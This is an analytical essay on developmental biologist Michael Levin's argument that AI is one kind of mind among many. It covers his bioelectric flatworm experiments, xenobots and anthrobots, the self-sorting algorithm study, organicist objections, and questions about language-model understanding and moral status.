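# Michael Levin on AI as One Kind of Mind Among Many

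## Levin's thesis and the biology it comes from

Michael Levin is a developmental biologist at Tufts University, where he directs the Allen Discovery Center. He trained in computer science as well as biology, took a doctorate in genetics at Harvard and has run his own laboratory since 2000. The laboratory studies how groups of cells build and repair a body, and especially how electrical signals between ordinary body cells, as well as between nerve cells, guide this work. Levin hopes to use the results in regenerative medicine. He also draws on them to argue that artificial intelligence occupies one small region in a wide space of possible minds, which also includes cells, organs, cyborgs (bodies that combine living and machine parts) and engineered organisms.

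Levin's *Artificial Intelligences*, published in the journal *Advanced Intelligent Systems* in 2025, is the academic statement of that position. In the abstract, Levin calls the current debate about AI "notably incomplete". He argues that its participants overlook basic facts of developmental biology and two young fields, diverse intelligence (the study of unfamiliar kinds of minds) and synthetic morphology (the building of new living forms). His larger claim is that debates about intelligent machines are about "universal existential questions facing biological beings, not just AI". He expects humans to modify themselves and make new kinds of creatures, and he thinks inherited ideas of what a person is will no longer hold once these beings exist. In his view, human flourishing depends on some understanding of the range of possible beings.

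Levin had already made much of this case in *Noema*, a magazine for general readers. *The Space Of Possible Minds* appeared there on April 17, 2024, according to the Levin Lab's list of his popular essays, *Science for the Public*. It met resistance from mechanists, who hold that physics and chemistry fully explain living things as machines, and from organicists, who hold that living things have an organisation machines lack. Levin answered both groups in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI* on September 3, 2024. A third essay, *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, followed on March 18, 2025.

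The article's preprint, *AI: a Bridge toward Diverse Intelligence and Humanity's Future*, shares wording with the first essay, including Levin's prediction that new kinds of beings "will shatter untenable old narratives of what we are". The journal abstract uses the milder "disrupt". This overlap makes the essays a fair guide to his reasoning. The account below credits the article only with the thesis in its abstract. It takes the argument mainly from the two 2024 essays, Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), and *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), which Levin wrote with the cognitive scientist Giovanni Pezzulo.

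Levin's argument rests mostly on embryology. Every person began as an egg cell, and Pezzulo and Levin point out that embryology reveals no step at which a blob of chemicals suddenly acquires a mind. Levin uses this to answer people who doubt that a machine can understand anything because it only follows physical laws. He replies that they too grew, by small steps, out of matter that follows the same laws. In *The Space Of Possible Minds* he extends the comparison to childhood. Children babble, copy the speech of adults and talk about things they have never experienced, which are the failings that critics find in language models. The comparison shows that a mind still taking shape can have these failings, but it gives no reason to think that every system with them is on its way to having a mind.

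### Intelligence, TAME and the cognitive light cone

Diverse intelligence is the study of problem-solving and goal-seeking in systems of any material, scale or origin. A field that broad needs a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention brains, so Levin uses the psychologist William James's definition of it as the ability to reach a fixed goal by variable means. Pezzulo and Levin illustrate it with thirst. A person who wants water can open a refrigerator or ask a waiter, and a castaway can light a fire to attract a passing ship.

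They apply the same test to tissue. In cross-section, a newt's kidney tubule normally consists of eight to ten cells arranged around a hollow. When experimenters give newt embryos extra copies of their genome, the cells grow larger and fewer of them make up the tube. If the cells are enormous, a single one bends around itself to form the hollow. The tubule comes out the same, but it forms through the bending of one cell's internal skeleton instead of communication between cells.

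A marble reaches the bottom of a bowl from any starting point, so reaching one end by variable paths is not enough for intelligence. In the journal version of *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin also ties the degree of intelligence to a system's ability to move away from its goal for a while in order to reach it. A marble can't do this, but a dog does it when the way around a fence leads first in the wrong direction.

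TAME, the framework that gives that paper its title, is Levin's proposal for finding out how much mind a system has by testing which kind of intervention changes its behaviour most efficiently. A clock has to be rewired or rebuilt, a thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog responds to training, and a person responds to reasons. Levin calls this ordering a spectrum of persuadability. A system's material does not determine its place on the spectrum, and neither does whether it evolved or was engineered.

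Levin defends using one vocabulary across the whole spectrum by noting that Newton used "gravity" for both falling objects and the moon, rather than inventing a second word, "shmavity", for the moon. He also allows that the degree of agency depends partly on who is trying to predict and control the system. A system's place on the spectrum is thus a finding about which tools work for predicting and controlling it, not about experience. Levin leaves consciousness aside for most of the paper.

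Levin compares systems by their "cognitive light cone", the scale in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. The name comes from physics, where a light cone marks the region of space and time that a signal from an event can reach. Pezzulo and Levin use "goal" to mean a preferred state toward which a system steers, without implying that the system is aware. A bacterium's cone covers the concentration of sugar in its immediate surroundings. A person can buy and store sugar to bake a cake, and can also work to stabilise world food prices over the coming century, a goal that extends past their own death.

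Collectives such as the cells that rebuild a salamander's lost limb fall between these extremes. Each cell regulates its own chemistry on a scale of microns and minutes, while the group restores a structure far larger than any one cell. Levin describes cancer in the same terms. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, he writes that cancerous cells disconnect from the body's electrical network and return to the small goals of single-celled life. In his account, their selves shrink but don't become more selfish.

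Space and time are only the easiest parts of the cone to draw. Pezzulo and Levin divide time into memory of the past and anticipation of the future, and they add further dimensions:

- the size and complexity of the goals;
- the variety of means available for reaching them;
- the complexity of the problems the system faces;
- the "radius of care", meaning the range of outcomes and other beings that its activity takes into account.

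These dimensions need not grow together, because a way of life can require much of one capacity and little of another. A honey bee navigates over long distances but may have little grasp of the past or future. A wide reach in one dimension is therefore poor evidence of reach in the others, and there may be no single way to rank two very different systems. Pezzulo and Levin offer the cone as a guide to building better machines. They disclose that Levin's laboratory receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company seeking to enter biologically inspired AI.

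### The two-headed flatworms

The experiment that best shows how Levin moves from biology to talking about goals uses planarians, small flatworms that regrow whatever a cut removes and stop when the worm is complete. A fragment cut from the trunk must grow a head at one wound and a tail at the other. Levin's group looks to voltage for the difference between the two ends. Ion channels set the voltage across each cell's outer membrane, and gap junctions, protein channels that join neighbouring cells, pass electrical signals through the tissue. In a normal fragment, the cells at the end that will form a head are depolarised, meaning that the voltage across their membranes is reduced. A voltage-sensitive dye makes the pattern visible.

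In 2017 Fallon Durant, Levin and four colleagues published an experiment on this system in the *Biophysical Journal*. They briefly exposed trunk fragments of the worm *Dugesia japonica* to octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. Tufts University's *Researchers reveal bioelectric patterns guiding worms' regenerative body plan after injury* (2017) reports that 25 percent of the fragments grew into worms with two heads, 72 percent into normal-looking worms with one head, and about 3 percent did not develop properly.

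The drug had also altered the one-headed majority, although these worms looked normal and the researchers at first assumed it had not affected them. When the researchers cut those worms again, repeatedly over several months in ordinary spring water, the pieces grew into two-headed and one-headed worms in the same ratio as before, roughly one to three.

Worms that already had two heads also kept the trait when researchers cut them in plain water. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, a review of such experiments, reports that the pieces continued to grow two heads long after the drug had left their tissues.

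Octanol does not alter the worms' DNA sequence and becomes undetectable a few hours after they return to clean water, according to *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, a study in which the same treatment gave another flatworm species abnormally shaped heads. Durant and colleagues looked for the hidden alteration in the one-headed worms' tissue structure, marker gene activity and stem cell distribution, but found it instead in the voltage pattern.

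Briefly disrupting communication between cells can change the body that a worm with normal DNA regrows, and the change can last for months and through repeated injuries. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin treats the voltage pattern as a stored goal, comparable to the setting on a thermostat, and the altered pattern as a false memory of what a correct worm looks like. His best evidence is that some altered worms have one head and normal anatomy, yet their tissue is already depolarised at both ends before any cut. The pattern therefore cannot merely reflect the worm's current body, and Levin takes it to represent what the cells should build if an injury occurs. A different electrical intervention can return two-headed worms to normal.

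The octanol experiments alone could not show that voltage was responsible, because gap junctions also carry small molecules between cells. Results with other drugs support the role of voltage. Researchers have produced two-headed worms with ivermectin, which opens chloride channels and in a suitable solution depolarises the tissue, and headless worms with a compound that shifts the voltage the other way. *The Biophysical Regulation of Target Morphology in the Planarian Flatworm* (Durant, 2018) adds evidence that electrical signals help to establish which end is which before the first known difference in gene activity between the ends.

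Genes nonetheless control the same outcome. Silencing the gene *β-catenin-1* makes planarians grow heads at any wound, as *An insight into planarian regeneration* recounts. The gene belongs to the Wnt pathway, a chain of molecular signals that most accounts of planarian regeneration treat as the main regulator of head and tail. Voltage may act upstream of this pathway, as Durant proposes, and the lasting change may still depend on both. A computer model in *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* reproduces the results of ten major disturbances to the molecular network and predicts what various sections of two-headed worms regrow. It bases its predictions on chemical gradients and nerve signals, without attributing goals to the cells.

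The thermostat analogy also doesn't fit the proportions well. A thermostat set to a new temperature produces that temperature, but the altered one-headed worms produced two heads only about a quarter of the time. Durant's description of an electrical network with several stable outcomes fits these numbers better than a memory that specifies two heads.

The philosopher Wiktor Rorot (2026), in *Looking for keys in model organisms*, examines this step from result to interpretation. Researchers use ideas from the study of brains, such as stored information, to interpret the cells' electrical activity. Rorot warns that it would then be circular to cite the worms as independent proof that those ideas hold for brains. Another risk is crediting one structure with a whole function and overlooking parts that are always present in the background. Rorot judges the flatworm work stronger on this point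 than comparable claims about "plant neurobiology", because Levin's group alters the signals and observes what changes.

The word "goal" is defensible here in the minimal sense that TAME requires. A flatworm fragment repairs damage until it reaches a particular form and then stops, whereas a light switch only holds a state until someone changes it. Nothing in the experiment indicates that the cells feel or want anything. Levin notes in the TAME paper that other scientists can test his hypotheses about electrical networks without accepting the philosophical view that there are "minds everywhere".

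### What Levin does not claim

In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, Levin writes that he is not arguing that popular AI architectures "have anything like a human mind", though readers who meet his ideas through the debate about chatbots often think he is. He also does not argue that these architectures use the principles of self-construction that he thinks produce agency and selfhood in living things. He was writing in April 2024 about the systems of that time, and he grants in the same passage that AI raises a few problems of its own.

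Levin corrects a different misreading in his reply to critics: "I do not claim that cognitive beings (including living beings) are computers". His reason is that "computer", "machine" and "learning agent" are names for ways of dealing with a system, and none of them captures everything about it. A surgeon and a friend can approach the same person with different concepts, each suited to its purpose. Levin also thinks it is too early to say where any given AI belongs on the spectrum, because nobody has a good account of what true intelligence or an inner perspective requires.

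## Why Levin rejects a sharp line between organisms and machines

If nobody can yet say where a given system belongs on the spectrum of persuadability, calling it a machine does not settle the matter in advance. Levin defends that conclusion in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, where he runs three arguments together. They are easier to judge apart:

1. Development: every person grew from a single cell, and no step along the way turned chemistry into mind. Therefore mind comes in degrees, and no sharp line separates beings with minds from physical mechanisms.
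2. Hybrids: engineers could combine living and artificial parts in any proportion. No particular proportion marks the point where a mind begins or ends. Therefore "organism" and "machine" are not exclusive categories, and neither label settles whether something has a mind.
3. Interaction: "machine" and "mind" name tools for dealing with a system. Only experiment can show which tools work. Therefore the choice between the words is an experimental question, and both may suit the same system.

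### Gradual change and differences of kind

The standard reply to the first two arguments is that a gradual change can still end in a real difference. No exact moment separates day from night, yet noon differs from midnight. Likewise, an embryo could gradually acquire a mind, and a body could gradually lose one as engineers replaced its parts. The two arguments refute a critic whose view requires an exact border, but they don't show that the beginning and end of a gradual change are alike.

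The argument from development has another gap, because every stage from egg to adult is alive and the series never reaches a machine. Levin needs the hybrids to extend the argument to computers, but a complete series from living body to machine is still a thought experiment.

Levin puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants sharp categories, because evolution and embryology both proceed by small steps. In an interview with Thought Economics, he calls a continuum "the null hypothesis", the assumption that stands until evidence overturns it. He is happy to name areas of the continuum, so he can accept "day" and "night" as useful words. The remaining dispute is whether organisms share some property that machines lack and that a mind requires.

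Levin's rule is fair as a demand for reasons but weaker as evidence, because a gradual change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in the result. Water, for example, cools steadily and then freezes at a definite temperature.

Levin also argues from interaction, and this argument doesn't depend on gradual change. At the clock's end of the spectrum, a person only predicts and controls the system. Toward the other end, Levin writes, the relationship runs in both directions, and people make themselves vulnerable to the other being and benefit from its agency. Even the makers of one system may choose different words for it. In *Biological Robots*, the four scientists who made the first xenobots (tiny moving bodies built from frog cells) each define the term "xenobot". Sam Kriegman treats it as a synonym for "reconfigurable organisms", Levin uses it for a kind of "proto-organism", and Douglas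 Blackiston avoids it as non-technical.

This argument cannot contradict the organicist claim that living things have a special organisation, because that claim is about the living things themselves and the argument rests on a finding about tools.

Mechanists also object to the vocabulary of goals. Levin told Thought Economics that biology students are taught that nothing in a regrowing limb knows when to stop and that chemistry is the right level of description. He thinks this was sensible when the only choices were "dumb like rocks" and "smart like humans and angels". But since the 1940s, cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, has described machines with goals and memories. This reply justifies saying that a limb has a goal in the sense that a thermostat has one. It also concedes most of the mechanists' position, because a thermostat's parts fully explain how it reaches its goal.

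### Xenobots and anthrobots

Levin and his collaborators make living bodies that have never existed before and ask where their abilities come from. The first were the xenobots, named after the frog *Xenopus laevis*. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies candidate designs and keeps the best, to find shapes that would move in simulation. They then built the shapes from frog skin and heart muscle cells. Each contained several hundred cells and moved as the muscle pulsed. Kriegman said in an article carried by Scientific American that the result was "almost like a wind-up toy".

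Later xenobots needed no design. In *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025) took a patch of future skin from an early frog embryo and left it in salt solution, without sculpting, drugs or genetic changes. Within seven days it became a ball that swims by beating its cilia, the hair-like projections on its surface. These xenobots change how they move in response to sound vibrations, which frog embryos of the same age do not.

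Anthrobots are the human counterpart. In *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) grew them from single cells taken from the lining of adult airways. Over two weeks in a gel, a cell multiplied into a hollow ball with its cilia facing inward. The researchers then dissolved the gel and moved the balls into a liquid. Within a week, the cilia turned outward and many of the balls began to swim. They measure 30 to 500 microns across, travel at 5 to 50 microns per second and live for 45 to 60 days. About half of the 2,281 balls the researchers examined did not move during three weeks of observation.

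In the most striking experiment, the researchers scratched a gap in a sheet of human nerve cells in a dish, let several anthrobots fuse into a clump, and placed the clump across the gap. In five of ten trials the clump stayed attached to both sides for three days, and each time the nerve cells beneath it grew across the gap until they were as dense as in the undamaged sheet. A piece of agarose, an inert gel, had no such effect, which rules out simple pressure as the cause. But any clump of living airway cells might do the same by releasing chemicals, and Gumuskaya and colleagues do not yet know which property of the anthrobots matters. The anthrobots also did not find and bridge the wound unaided, since the researchers put the clumps in position.

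Levin argues that evolution never selected anything for being a good xenobot or anthrobot. He adds in the Thought Economics interview that people normally get competent behaviour by writing it, evolving it or training it, and that none of these happened here. That is true of the later bodies as wholes, but not of the first xenobots, because a computer had evolved their shapes. Selection also shaped the parts in every case, since frog skin carries cilia in the embryo and airway cells use theirs inside the body. Gumuskaya and colleagues note that other laboratories had recently made similar balls with outward-facing cilia as models of the lung.

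Some biologists suspect that the behaviour is an atavism, a return of something the cells' single-celled ancestors once did. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne (2026), in *More wrongheaded non-naturalism in biology*, passes on this explanation and says nobody has tested it. Gene activity is compatible with it. Most of the shifts that Pai and colleagues found in xenobots were toward evolutionarily ancient genes. In anthrobots, Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025), in *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, found changed activity in 8,992 of 22,518 gene transcripts, again with a shift toward older genes. The number of active genes in the oldest class rose about 5 percent, from 3,812 in the source cells to 4,004 in ten-day-old anthrobots. This increase doesn't show that those genes cause the swimming or the repair.

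### Numbers that sort themselves

Xenobots and anthrobots consist entirely of living cells, so an organicist can accept all these results and still hold that organisms and machines are sharply different. Evidence against that distinction has to come from something that is not alive. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for such evidence in short computer programs that put numbers in order. They chose these programs because every component is visible, so no undiscovered mechanism could explain a surprising result.

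Normally one program controls the whole list. In this study each of 100 numbers, which the researchers call cells, ran its own rule:

- Under bubble sort, a cell compares itself with its neighbours and swaps with one if the two are out of order.
- Under insertion sort, a cell swaps only to the left, and only once everything to its left is in order.
- Under selection sort, a cell has a target place, at first the far left. It swaps with the occupant if the occupant's number is larger, and otherwise its target moves one place to the right.

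The researchers also made some cells defective. Some could not start a swap but could be moved by other cells, and others could not move at all. The self-sorting lists ended with fewer errors than the traditional programs. With one movable defective cell, bubble sort finished without error in all 100 runs. With three, bubble sort averaged 2.64 errors and selection sort averaged 13.24. When the three defective cells could not move at all, selection sort did better, with 2.91 errors to bubble sort's 5.37.

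In the list 3, 4, 1, 2, for example, only the neighbours 4 and 1 are out of order, so under the bubble rule they must swap first. "Sortedness" in the study is the percentage of cells larger than the cell to their left, with the first cell counted as correct.

| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order, neighbours or not |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 75% | 4 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 50% | 3 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 75% | 2 |
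| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

If the 4 is defective but movable, the outcome is the same, because its smaller neighbour can start each swap. Two defective cells can get stuck side by side in the wrong order, since neither can start a swap.

Sortedness falls from 75 to 50 percent before it recovers. Zhang and colleagues call such a dip "delayed gratification" and score it by comparing the later gain with the loss. With three defective cells instead of none, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.37 for bubble sort and from 1.1 to 1.19 for insertion sort. Selection sort showed no clear trend. The researchers conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack in response to obstacles rather than at random, and Levin counts such detours as a mark of intelligence.

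The last column of the table gives a reason for doubt. Under the bubble and insertion rules, each swap exchanges two neighbours that are in the wrong order, so it removes one wrong pair and creates none. By that count, the list never moves away from its goal, with or without defective cells, and the apparent detour comes from the choice of measure. A cell under either rule also cannot get past an immovable neighbour. Selection sort does allow a real detour, because its cells swap over a distance. Zhang and colleagues draw an example in which a cell with the value 3 cannot take the third place and goes to the fourth instead. But selection sort is the one algorithm in which more defects did not clearly lead to more backtracking.

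The second surprise came when the researchers gave different rules to cells in the same list. No cell could detect which rule another followed, but cells with the same rule clustered during the sort and separated again by the end. The researchers measured clustering as the share of cells whose neighbour follows the same rule. This share starts and ends at 0.5. As a control, they labelled the cells as two types but gave them all the same rule.

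| Mixture | Peak, same rule under two labels | Peak, two different rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

The controls also rise above 0.5, presumably because a peak is the highest point of a fluctuating value. The fair comparison is therefore with the controls, and against them the effect is statistically clear but modest.

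The clustering also has a simpler explanation than attraction between cells of the same type. Lists that use only selection sort finish in about 1,095 swaps, compared with roughly 2,449 for bubble and 2,483 for insertion. Fast cells could reach their places early and stay clustered there until the slow ones arrive. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using each number from 1 to 10 ten times, so that equal numbers could stay clustered in a finished list. The clusters lasted to the end in both mixtures that included selection sort, at 0.65 and 0.70. In the mixture of bubble and insertion, whose speeds are similar, clustering peaked early, at 0.63. The researchers accept that differences in speed can explain this pattern. The small effect that remains for bubble and insertion may also come from timing, since insertion cells, unlike bubble cells, have to wait for the cells to their left.

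The study's conclusion allows for this, stating that "there is no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules, though people may fail to predict it. Levin goes further in the Thought Economics interview, saying that the gap between what programmers put in and what they get out shows "we're missing something very fundamental". If timing explains the clusters, this case shows only that people failed to predict something they could have predicted.

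### The step to non-physical patterns

*Ingressing Minds* (Levin, 2026), published in the journal *Philosophies* in September 2026, is about what Levin thinks is missing. It builds on Platonism, the view that mathematical truths exist independently of people and the physical world. Levin extends this view to minds.

Levin sets out the steps in *A short argument on Platonic Space* (2026). He argues that facts about prime numbers are not physical facts, since no physics experiment finds them and no change to the constants of nature would alter them. Mathematicians discover them rather than invent them. Anyone who starts from basic set theory eventually arrives at the same value for *e*, the base of natural logarithms, and cannot choose it. Such patterns matter in the physical world, and evolution can use them without having to produce them.

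*Ingressing Minds* adds three hypotheses. The first is that the patterns range from inert mathematical truths to active ones, some of which are kinds of minds. The second is that mind relates to body as mathematics relates to physics. The third is that machines, like living beings, draw on the patterns to some degree. The paper describes bodies, "whether living, engineered, or hybrid", as interfaces through which patterns enter the world (quoted in Jack Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 474*, 2026).

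Levin's argument depends most on the first hypothesis, which has the least support. A truth about prime numbers limits what can happen but has no goals, so the premise that mathematics is discovered isn't enough to place minds on the same scale as mathematical truths.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026), Levin wrote on X that none of his unpopular positions had met more pushback than this theory. He apologised to collaborators and colleagues "for any shrapnel" and added that time would tell. Coyne, who admires Levin's earlier work but says he has not yet read the new paper, calls the theory untestable and compares it to Intelligent Design, whose supporters treat gaps in biological knowledge as evidence of a designer.

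Levin insists that the idea can drive new experiments. It may well, but an experiment can be worth running without supporting the theory that prompted it. A laboratory cataloguing what new bodies do would work the same way whether the patterns exist in their own realm or follow from physics and mathematics. Levin comes close to granting this. He is "not sure how much" of his later argument would change if people generated the patterns instead of discovering them, because scientists would still have to study their range.

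Levin's case for continuity does not need a non-physical realm, since his earlier arguments from development, hybrids and interaction make no use of one. Such a realm would not establish continuity either, because a traditional dualist could believe in it and hold that only living bodies have access to it. Invoking it may even lose Levin allies. He opens his 2024 essay by saying that people once used an immaterial essence to separate humans from machines, and that modern science has made that line hard to keep. A mechanist who agreed with him there now has to accept something immaterial in everything.

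### The organicist objection

Organicists offer the kind of argument for a sharp category that Levin asks for. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, Johannes Jaeger (2023) names three differences between living and algorithmic systems. An organism manufactures itself and can therefore set its own goals, whereas an algorithm gets its target from someone outside. An organism's instructions are inseparable from its material, while computer engineers keep software as independent of hardware as they can. An organism also lives in a world where most problems have no precise definition, whereas an algorithm works only on problems that somebody has defined. Jaeger concludes that algorithms, including artificial "agents", can only mimic agency.

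In the 2024 essay, Levin first asks organicists why evolution should have "an eternal monopoly" on producing systems with goals and preferences, when it works by random mutation and engineers can work by design. He then argues that an algorithm does not fully describe a machine, just as chemistry does not fully describe a person. He also asks his critics to say where a paramecium and a part-artificial human fall in their scheme, and to look beyond living things for the quality they consider special to life. He spends much of the essay explaining resistance as a product of fear and insecurity, but the organicists could be right even if those were their motives.

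The question about evolution is a good challenge to the view that no artefact could ever be an agent. It is weaker against Jaeger, who objects to algorithms, because a machine that built and maintained itself might meet the first of his conditions. The claim that algorithms amount to more than their rules relies on the sorting study, where the rules and their timing seem enough to explain the results. Levin does not claim that popular AI architectures build and maintain themselves. He and Jaeger still disagree about whether engineers could give a machine that ability, and whether a small degree of it would count.

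## Where Levin places today's AI and what he thinks it may be owed

Levin does not give any particular AI system a position on his spectrum, but he does name things that current systems lack. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, Levin contrasts the human body, whose cells and organs pursue goals of their own, with the "flat, single-layer architecture" of today's AI, which runs on reliable parts with very little agency. Pezzulo and Levin turn this contrast into five design principles that they find throughout biology and mostly miss in machines:

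1. Organisms are autonomous from the start. A bacterium swims in straight "runs" and changes direction in random "tumbles". It tumbles more often when conditions get worse, so it drifts toward food, and nobody supplies the goal. In AI, people choose the training data, define the task and often shape the rewards, and engineers tend to treat autonomy as a feature to add later.
2. Organisms grow out of active parts. In animal brains, newer circuits for defence work alongside older ones instead of replacing them, like the successive walls of a medieval castle. Most AI consists of one central system on passive hardware, and it rarely builds new skills on old ones.
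3. Organisms keep rebuilding themselves. A caterpillar largely destroys and remodels its brain on the way to becoming a butterfly, yet Levin told Thought Economics that the butterfly remembers what experimenters taught the caterpillar. Most artificial networks keep a fixed architecture, and training them on something new can erase what they learned before, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting.
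4. Organisms make use of physical limits. Gravity and the structure of the legs do part of the work of walking, and some robots exploit this so well that they walk with no active control. A few AI methods build physical laws into a network, but they remain marginal.
5. Signals run through the whole body, and goals that belong to the whole direct the parts. When experimenters graft a tail onto a salamander's flank, it slowly turns into a limb. The cells at its tip become fingers, although nothing has injured them. Most artificial networks have fixed signalling rules, and a goal of the whole network has little power to reshape its parts.

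These differences in construction matter to intelligence only if they limit what a system can do. Pezzulo and Levin think they do, and write that organisms' flexibility and ability to take on new kinds of problems "remain largely unparalleled in current AI systems". Astonishing Labs, the company that funds Levin's laboratory, works on biologically inspired AI and stands to gain if that is right. The claim is therefore worth comparing with what machines did in the year the paper appeared.

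METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time people need for them. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Horizons had been doubling about every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential gains in some abilities on an updated set of tasks, some of them far longer. The trend is more certain than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it and found that the doubling time barely changed, while errors in estimating how long people need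 could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. More can go wrong in a longer task, so a program can hardly finish one without noticing its mistakes and trying another route, which is flexibility in James's sense of a fixed goal and variable means.

But the testers set all of those goals. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Pezzulo and Levin distinguish flexibility from "scalability", which is close to finding a problem worth solving, and their claim holds up better for scalability. They grant that generative AI may be quite flexible within tasks that people set, and that methods for more autonomous learning are spreading fast.

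The clearest remaining difference between language models and organisms is that no language model has to keep itself alive. Pezzulo and Levin call this kind of autonomy a precondition for everything else in organisms, "but not necessarily in artificial systems". The difference therefore doesn't show that AI must be less intelligent.

### Do language models understand?

Many critics hold that language models manipulate symbols without understanding them, because the models have never experienced the things their words refer to. Levin responds by comparing the models to children, who also confabulate and talk about things they have never encountered. He adds that adults, too, speak confidently about much that they know only from other people.

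This reply refutes the argument that confabulation and second-hand knowledge rule out understanding, because if they did, nobody would understand anything. It doesn't answer another argument, which concerns how a speaker corrects mistakes. A child who calls a cow a dog can walk up to the cow, and an adult who has never seen Antarctica has at least touched ice. A model that learned only from text has no such contact with the world.

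Levin suggests that human users serve as a powerful "body" for a language model, because they move money and use natural resources in response to what it writes. But a body also provides feedback, and a model learns nothing from a sale it brought about unless someone puts the outcome into its input or training. Agents that run code and read the error messages do get feedback, at least during a task.

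Levin also objects that few critics define understanding in humans, and that people have no good theory of it beyond the feeling that they understand. The objection is fair, but it means his side has no theory either. Pezzulo and Levin propose borrowing methods from the psychology of animals and young children, who also cannot explain themselves. An experimenter varies the materials, adds controls that catch shortcuts and studies which kinds of mistakes occur. Such work could show whether a model's confabulations resemble a child's and fade for the same reasons, which using the same word for both doesn't establish.

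Levin has since gone further and questioned whether a model's words are evidence of anything inside it. In people, he told Thought Economics, evolution keeps speech fairly well connected to thought. In language models, he doesn't know whether the connection is good, absent or somewhere in between. When a model denies having a mind, he said, "We force it to say that". He makes the same point in Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation 1 with Nora Belrose*, an episode of his podcast, calling the language "a red herring". Belrose leads research at the nonprofit EleutherAI on how AI models work inside.

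He bases this suspicion on the sorting study, whose programs seemed to do things nobody had asked of them. The study is weak evidence if timing explains the result. A better reason is that models learn to talk about feelings from human writing, and developers then train them in how to describe themselves, so a model could use the words without having the feelings.

Robert Long, who founded the research organisation Eleos AI, has a similar view in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He sees reasons to question what models report about their own welfare ("Do you really, though?") but doesn't dismiss it. According to the episode notes, asking Anthropic's model Claude about its own experience activates neurons linked to feigned happiness. Researchers can therefore compare a model's words with its internal activity. But those neurons may represent only the idea of pretending, and might also fire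 when the model reads a novel.

Levin's later position limits his earlier one, because if a model's words are poor evidence about its mind, its childlike mistakes with words are poor evidence too.

### Two moral errors

Levin wants moral concern to depend on what a being is like, whatever its origin or material. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, he calls it an illusion that people "can definitively rule out AIs' moral worth" because of how they originated or what they are made of. He gave Thought Economics two thought experiments to support this. In one, a shiny metal creature rolls out of a spaceship and hands over a poem it wrote during a thousand years of travel. Levin asks what criteria anyone could use to decide whether to take it seriously or turn it into a vacuum cleaner, and he answers that nobody has proper ones. In the other, a person going to live on Mars for the rest of their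 life asks for a human companion. Levin doubts that this person cares about the companion's genome or organs, and suggests that the size of the companion's cognitive light cone may matter more.

The example of the metal visitor is a good argument against judging by material alone, but origin can still matter as evidence. A love poem from a creature that had never met a human would be astonishing, while the same poem from a model trained on human poetry would be much easier to explain. The Mars example is less helpful because it concerns what someone wants from a companion, and a being could be dull company and still suffer.

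Levin thinks people can err by becoming attached to objects that seem to have minds but lack the agency to return a deep relationship, which he calls "objectophelia". He considers it even worse to "only love your own kind". His reason, given in the conversation with Belrose on Thoughtforms Life, is that people have always used trivial differences to conclude that others "don't suffer like we do". He fears they will do the same with artificial minds, which they could produce in enormous numbers. He also told Thought Economics that some groups of patients still receive less anaesthesia because others assume they feel less pain.

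Those cases show how much harm the error does when the victims can suffer. They don't show how likely it is that an AI system can, and the ranking depends on both. Let *p* be the probability that a system can suffer, *H* the harm of neglecting it if it can, and *C* the cost of protecting it if it cannot. Neglect has the higher expected cost when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If *H* is 100 times *C*, this holds once *p* exceeds 1/101, or about 1 percent. The history Levin cites supports a large *H*, but he doesn't estimate *p*. He also says little about *C*, which would grow with the number of machines just as *H* would. History is a poor guide to objectophelia because no earlier object could hold a conversation. His ranking is reasonable for any system with a fair chance of suffering, but unsettled for other systems.

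In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) build on Levin's continuum but treat attributing too much mind to a system and attributing too little as symmetrical errors. They propose measuring a model's stable dispositions, such as how easily a user can sway it, and deliberately leave open whether the model is conscious.

Levin's proposed test is the spectrum of persuadability. He notes in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin* that a guess about where a system falls on it can turn out too high or too low. A good argument in a prompt often changes what a language model writes, which would put the model near the human end of the spectrum, yet Levin thinks the language misleads people about what is inside. He therefore needs another criterion to tell a real response to reasons from an imitation.

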